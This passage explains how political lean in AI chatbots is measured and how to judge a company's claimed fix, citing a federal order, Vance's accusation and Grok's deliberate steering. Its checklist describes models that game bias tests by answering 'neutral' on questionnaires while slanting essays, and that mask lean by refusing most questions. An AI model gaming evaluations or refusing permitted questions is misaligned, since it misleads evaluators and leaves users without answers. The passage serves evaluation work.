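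The order forbids *intentional* partisan judgments, but much of the measured lean could come from web text and raters without anyone intending it. The order's two principles could also conflict, since reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained only on facts still leaned left. Under the disclosure rule, a company might comply by publishing a slanted system prompt, while a company whose model leaned by accident would have nothing to disclose.

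On 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major model of building secular and progressive views into the answers (webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026)). Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that the charge seems to spare Musk, the one owner "who's been caught doing it". Musk's Grok is the best-documented case of deliberate steering, but that doesn't show that other models have no slant.

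### How to judge a claimed fix

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot no longer leans left on public ownership. A tester should run the old and new versions side by side, with the settings that users get, and check six things:

- Did it improve on unseen questions? The company may have trained on the published test, or on questions much like it. The tester should write new ones, on topics that the announcement doesn't mention as well as those it does.
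- Does it treat both sides alike? Paired requests show whether the fix only moved the unequal treatment to the other side. Results for each topic matter too, because a shift right on taxes can hide a shift left on abortion, as happened with Grok.
- Do its free-form answers change? A model can learn to pick "neutral" on a questionnaire and still write essays that give one side the better arguments. The test should include essays, summaries and advice, with raters who don't know which version wrote them.
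- Does the fix work in other languages? Most of the tests behind these fixes are in English and about American politics. Native speakers should check the translations, since a change of one word can move the result.
- Are the answers still accurate? The tester needs a set of factual questions whose answers are awkward for the left, and another for the right. If the model gets more of either set wrong than before, the company has traded truth for the appearance of balance.
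- How often does it refuse? Suppose that out of 100 answers about the railways, the old version favoured nationalisation in 60, opposed it in 20 and was balanced in 20, a net lean of 40 points. The new version refuses 80 times, favours nationalisation 12 times, opposes it 4 times and is balanced 4 times. Counted over all 100 replies, the lean has dropped to 8 points. Among the 20 questions it actually answered, it is still 40.
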